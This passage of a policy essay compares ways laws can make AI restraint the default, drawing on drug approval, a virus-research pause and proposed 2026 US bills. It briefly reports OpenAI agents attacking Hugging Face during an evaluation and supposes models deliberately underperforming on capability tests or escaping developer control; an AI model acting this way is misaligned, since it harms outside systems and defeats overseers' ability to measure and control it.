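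Independent evaluators can also tell a government when a warning is wrong. According to Anthropic, American and British government testers and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. If the Commerce Department had asked such evaluators to check Amazon's report before acting, it might have found a smaller remedy than switching off both models worldwide. Evaluators who fear the government can't safely contradict it about whether a model is dangerous.

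Governments that constrain their leaders can make promises that outlast those leaders, though American presidents often give up this advantage by acting without Congress. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months because his successor could revoke it with a signature, whereas repealing a law would have required Congress. Xi has led China since 2012, longer than any American president can now serve, so his personal promise might last longer than an executive order. But a foreign government that relied on it would depend on one man's intentions and health.

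### How few cases there are

The evidence on how different kinds of government treat frontier AI is thin. Weeks could compare thousands of country-years, but nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and those two countries differ in far more than how they constrain their leaders. There is no well-documented case of any government stopping a frontier training run.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. As with the American order in June 2026, a democracy quickly stopped an AI product under a law it already had. Both cases count against the idea that only an unconstrained leader can act fast, but neither product stayed offline for long.

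Nuclear power is a closer comparison for how long a stop lasts. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down. China resumed approvals in late 2012. Germany's parliament passed a law to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023, under a different chancellor. A German court later ruled that the 2011 emergency shutdown of one plant had been unlawful, but the phase-out continued. Many people think Germany's decision was a mistake because it kept coal plants running longer. China's demand for electricity was growing much faster than Germany's, so the contrast can't show how much their political systems mattered.

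## Laws that make restraint the default

A law can make restraint the default by requiring permission before a company builds or releases a model. If officials do nothing, the model stays unbuilt or off the market. Most safety laws only add duties, such as publishing a safety plan, paying an auditor or reporting accidents, and the company can go ahead unless somebody stops it.

### Five forms

| Form | Who must act for work to go ahead | If nobody acts |
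|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A regulator approves the finished model | The model stays off the market |
| Licence for training | A regulator approves the planned training run | The run doesn't start |
| Automatic stop at a capability threshold | A regulator clears the model once it crosses the threshold | Work on the model stays stopped |
| Waiting period | Nobody | Work goes ahead when the time is up |
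| Pause with an end date | Nobody, unless legislators want to end it early | Work stops, then resumes on that date |

*Approval before release* leaves companies free to train a model and use it internally. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation.

A *licence for training* applies earlier, but the regulator has to judge a model that does not exist yet. It can check the company's security, its plans and its record with earlier models. The law also needs a threshold for the training runs it covers, usually an amount of computing, which makes the law prone to policy drift. Enforcement depends on knowing who has enough chips. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes older model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, that included hardware monitoring for this reason.

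US stock exchanges have automatic stops. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading normally halts for 15 minutes, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is serious. Measuring what an AI model can do takes more judgment than reading a share index. A company might choose easy tests or put off the hard ones, and a model might deliberately do badly. An automatic stop for AI would work better if outsiders ran the tests on fixed dates and a missed test triggered the stop.

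Under US law, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. They can then merge unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. The wait gives officials time to review the merger, but it achieves little if they lack the staff to do so.

During a pause with an end date, companies can buy chips and plan larger training runs. If they catch up quickly afterwards, the pause delays frontier AI development by less than its full length.

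### How drug approval reversed the default

US drug law reversed the default in two steps. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety. The next year, Congress made companies apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence that a new drug was safe. But if the FDA did not object, normally within 60 days, the company could sell it.

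In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, doubted the evidence of safety and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the agency's deadline to respond. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through just by missing that deadline. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. Although Kelsey kept the drug from being sold, Richardson-Merrell had already given American doctors about 2.5 million tablets for loosely regulated trials.

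In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. If the FDA missed its deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Congress also gave the agency more control over trials.

Some AI proposals resemble the 1938 law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing.

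### Why regulators fear approval more than delay

Once a law requires approval for new drugs, allowing a harmful one looks like an action, while withholding a good one does not. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified, and Congress can ask who signed the approval. Patients who die while a good drug awaits approval usually never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but he could find none on its failure to approve one.

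Here, omission bias favours restraint. Fear of blame led the president in the earlier example to let AI development continue, and the same fear would lead a regulator to delay a drug, even when the delay does more harm than approval would.

People who know that a delay is harming them can change the pressure on regulators. In October 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. Patients waiting for a cure that AI has not yet discovered would find it harder to organise, but AI companies would not have this problem because each would know which of its models was being delayed.

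### What the delay cost

The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. But the fall had begun before 1962, and other countries also saw declines. Some of the missing drugs would not have helped patients anyway. When the government reviewed 3,443 products that had entered the market under the 1938 law, it found 1,051 ineffective.

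Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Much of the earlier delay had therefore done more harm than good, and the country could reduce it while still requiring approval.

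Drug companies supported the fees because they couldn't sell anything new until a reviewer had time to read their applications. AI companies would similarly want a well-staffed regulator if the law required approval before release, but they would gain from a slow one if the law let them release models once a deadline passed.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory process. An AI model would be several generations out of date by then, so an AI regulator would have to decide in weeks or months. That would leave little time to discover harms that are rare or slow to appear.

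The drug precedent is also limited because the FDA can withdraw a harmful drug, and the number of people who have taken it limits the damage, while a sufficiently capable AI model might do irreversible damage. Excessive caution is easier to justify for such a model than for an ordinary chatbot, which is a reason to require approval only for the most capable models.

Approval can also weaken other restraints, because companies may argue that it protects them from lawsuits. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocked many state claims against makers of medical devices, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even if they comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself.

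### A temporary pause on virus research

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Accidents at government laboratories that summer had increased concern about such work.

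The pause was easy to impose because most American virologists depended on federal grants. Every grant needs a decision, so officials had only to stop making new ones. Frontier AI companies don't depend on grants, so the government would need a law to stop them in the same way.

Officials planned to keep the pause in place until the government had adopted a new policy, after a study of the risks and benefits. That took 38 months. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test treatments. Exemptions like these reduce the amount of useful research that a pause holds up, though each one depends on officials judging the danger correctly.

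In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews. A panel would examine risky projects before the government funded them, so the default for those projects was still to wait. Critics complained that the panel worked in secret and saw only a handful of projects, because other officials decided which ones to send it. A law that requires permission restrains very little if few projects fall within its definitions.

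### What the American bills would do

Congressional proposals became much stricter in the second half of 2026. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that the Great American AI Act, a draft from June, required disclosure rather than approval. In July, its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put developers into higher tiers based on how much they spent on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it a "visibility bill" because it mainly required transparency, independent audits and incident reports, though it also included an emergency power.

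By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading AI bills as of early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

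- The MONITOR Act would forbid companies to release an advanced model without approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on December 3. It reverses the default for release, but a company could still train a model and use it internally while waiting.

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If it set such bounds, the default would change for development too, because exceeding them would break the law. Until CAISI acted, companies could develop models at any speed.

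- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies would have new duties, but a model would reach the market unless officials blocked it.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate AI companies the most extensively, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its standards would start in July 2028. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately. Until the standards took effect, restraint would depend on the secretary deciding to use that power, so the default would be much the same as today.

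It is also still a discussion draft. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists the draft's sponsors as two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Sanders-Casar bill goes further than any of these. It would pause work without requiring officials to first find fault with a particular model. The bill did well in a September poll, but Congress has not passed it.

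Other proposals would not change the default. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The tracking would help officials decide when to intervene, but companies could continue development in the meantime.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic gave lawmakers a confidential draft bill that would have put the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Courts could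 halt a model for 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that nobody has used yet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. This is plausible because the Commerce Department's order in June did not have to meet that standard. After that order, Anthropic had good reason to want limits on the government's discretion, but the draft went well beyond preventing arbitrary orders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

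In November, Amodei published five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The company had also just delayed its next training run.

A fixed wait has an unusual advantage over a computing threshold because it slows development proportionally more as AI gets faster at improving itself. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of models with help from the previous one. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to at most 210 days, or less if useful work continues with the older model. If AI later shortens the building time to 30 days, the same wait stretches the cycle to as much as 120 days, four times as long.

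A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four such generations a year, however quickly its models worked, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Anthropic's trial may show whether a wait is practical, but the wait it uses is too short to restrain development much. Companies could weaken a longer wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a "much more powerful" model.

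### What the EU can stop

The EU's AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without the European Commission's approval, but it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a model stays on sale until the Commission uses these powers. Withdrawing a model from Europe wouldn't stop an American company from training its successor.

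| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What happens to a new model if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | It stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | It must still pass tests and meet the standards, once they are in force |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | The company can release it |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Proposed | Development stays paused |
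| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | The company can release it |
| Amodei's waiting period | Proposed; Anthropic is trying 14 days | The company can use it to build the next model after the wait |
| EU AI Act | In force | The company can release it |

### The same veto players, a different starting point

Once a strict limit becomes law, the veto players who made it hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. In the earlier example, A, B and C preferred limits of 2, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Starting from 0, they could agree only on a limit below 4.

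Now suppose the limit is already 8. A would accept any weaker limit, and B would accept one between 4 and 8. But C wants exactly 8 and refuses any change, so the limit stays at 8 even though A and B would both like to weaken it.

A would have blocked a move from 0 to 8 in ordinary times. But A prefers 8 to 0 once A's ideal rises above 4, which a serious accident might cause. If C proposed a limit of 8 at that moment, it could pass, and it would remain after A's ideal fell back to 2. This gives supporters of restraint a reason to prepare a bill before an accident, and opponents a reason to worry about laws passed in a panic.

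The protection isn't complete. A president could, without changing the law, appoint a regulator who approves every model. Congress could also attach exemptions to a spending bill that C wants for other reasons.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett warned in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that a pause might never end because limits are hard to repeal. He argued that as chips and methods improved, more people would be able to build dangerous models, so governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to enforce the pause. The world could miss out on much of the benefit of advanced AI while building a powerful system of surveillance.

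Some temporary measures have lasted much longer than planned. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu more contagious, and it lasted about a year. In 1998, Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

A short pause is harder to justify if it might become indefinite. If a one-year pause has a 20% chance of lasting 20 years, its expected length is 4.8 years. In the earlier example, a one-year delay had to lower the chance of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point to save lives on balance. A delay of 4.8 years would have to lower it by 0.6 percentage points, almost five times as much. Many people who favour a pause think it would lower the chance by far more than that.

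Supporters can reply by proposing an end date. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" was set to expire after ten years, and it ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. With an end date, A can remove the limit of 8 without C's consent by refusing to renew it, and policy returns to 0 unless the others accept a limit below 4. If a renewal needs three bodies to agree, at the same odds as before, the pause continues only 12.5% of the time. An end date is a good answer to Barnett, but it could also end a pause while the danger remains.

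Another reply is to name conditions for resuming, such as passing a particular safety test. This ties the length of the pause to the danger, but a badly chosen condition can make the pause last indefinitely. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Nearly 50 years later, the ban was still in force because the condition had not been met, and the companies that wanted to build plants could not meet it themselves.

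A pause on AI could combine the two. Work would resume on a fixed date, or earlier if independent evaluators found that developers had met published safety conditions. Legislators could allow one limited extension if the evaluators reported that a specific danger remained. They would also have to decide what happens if the evaluators fail to report in time. Companies would gain from delaying the tests if the pause then ended, as would opponents of AI if it continued.
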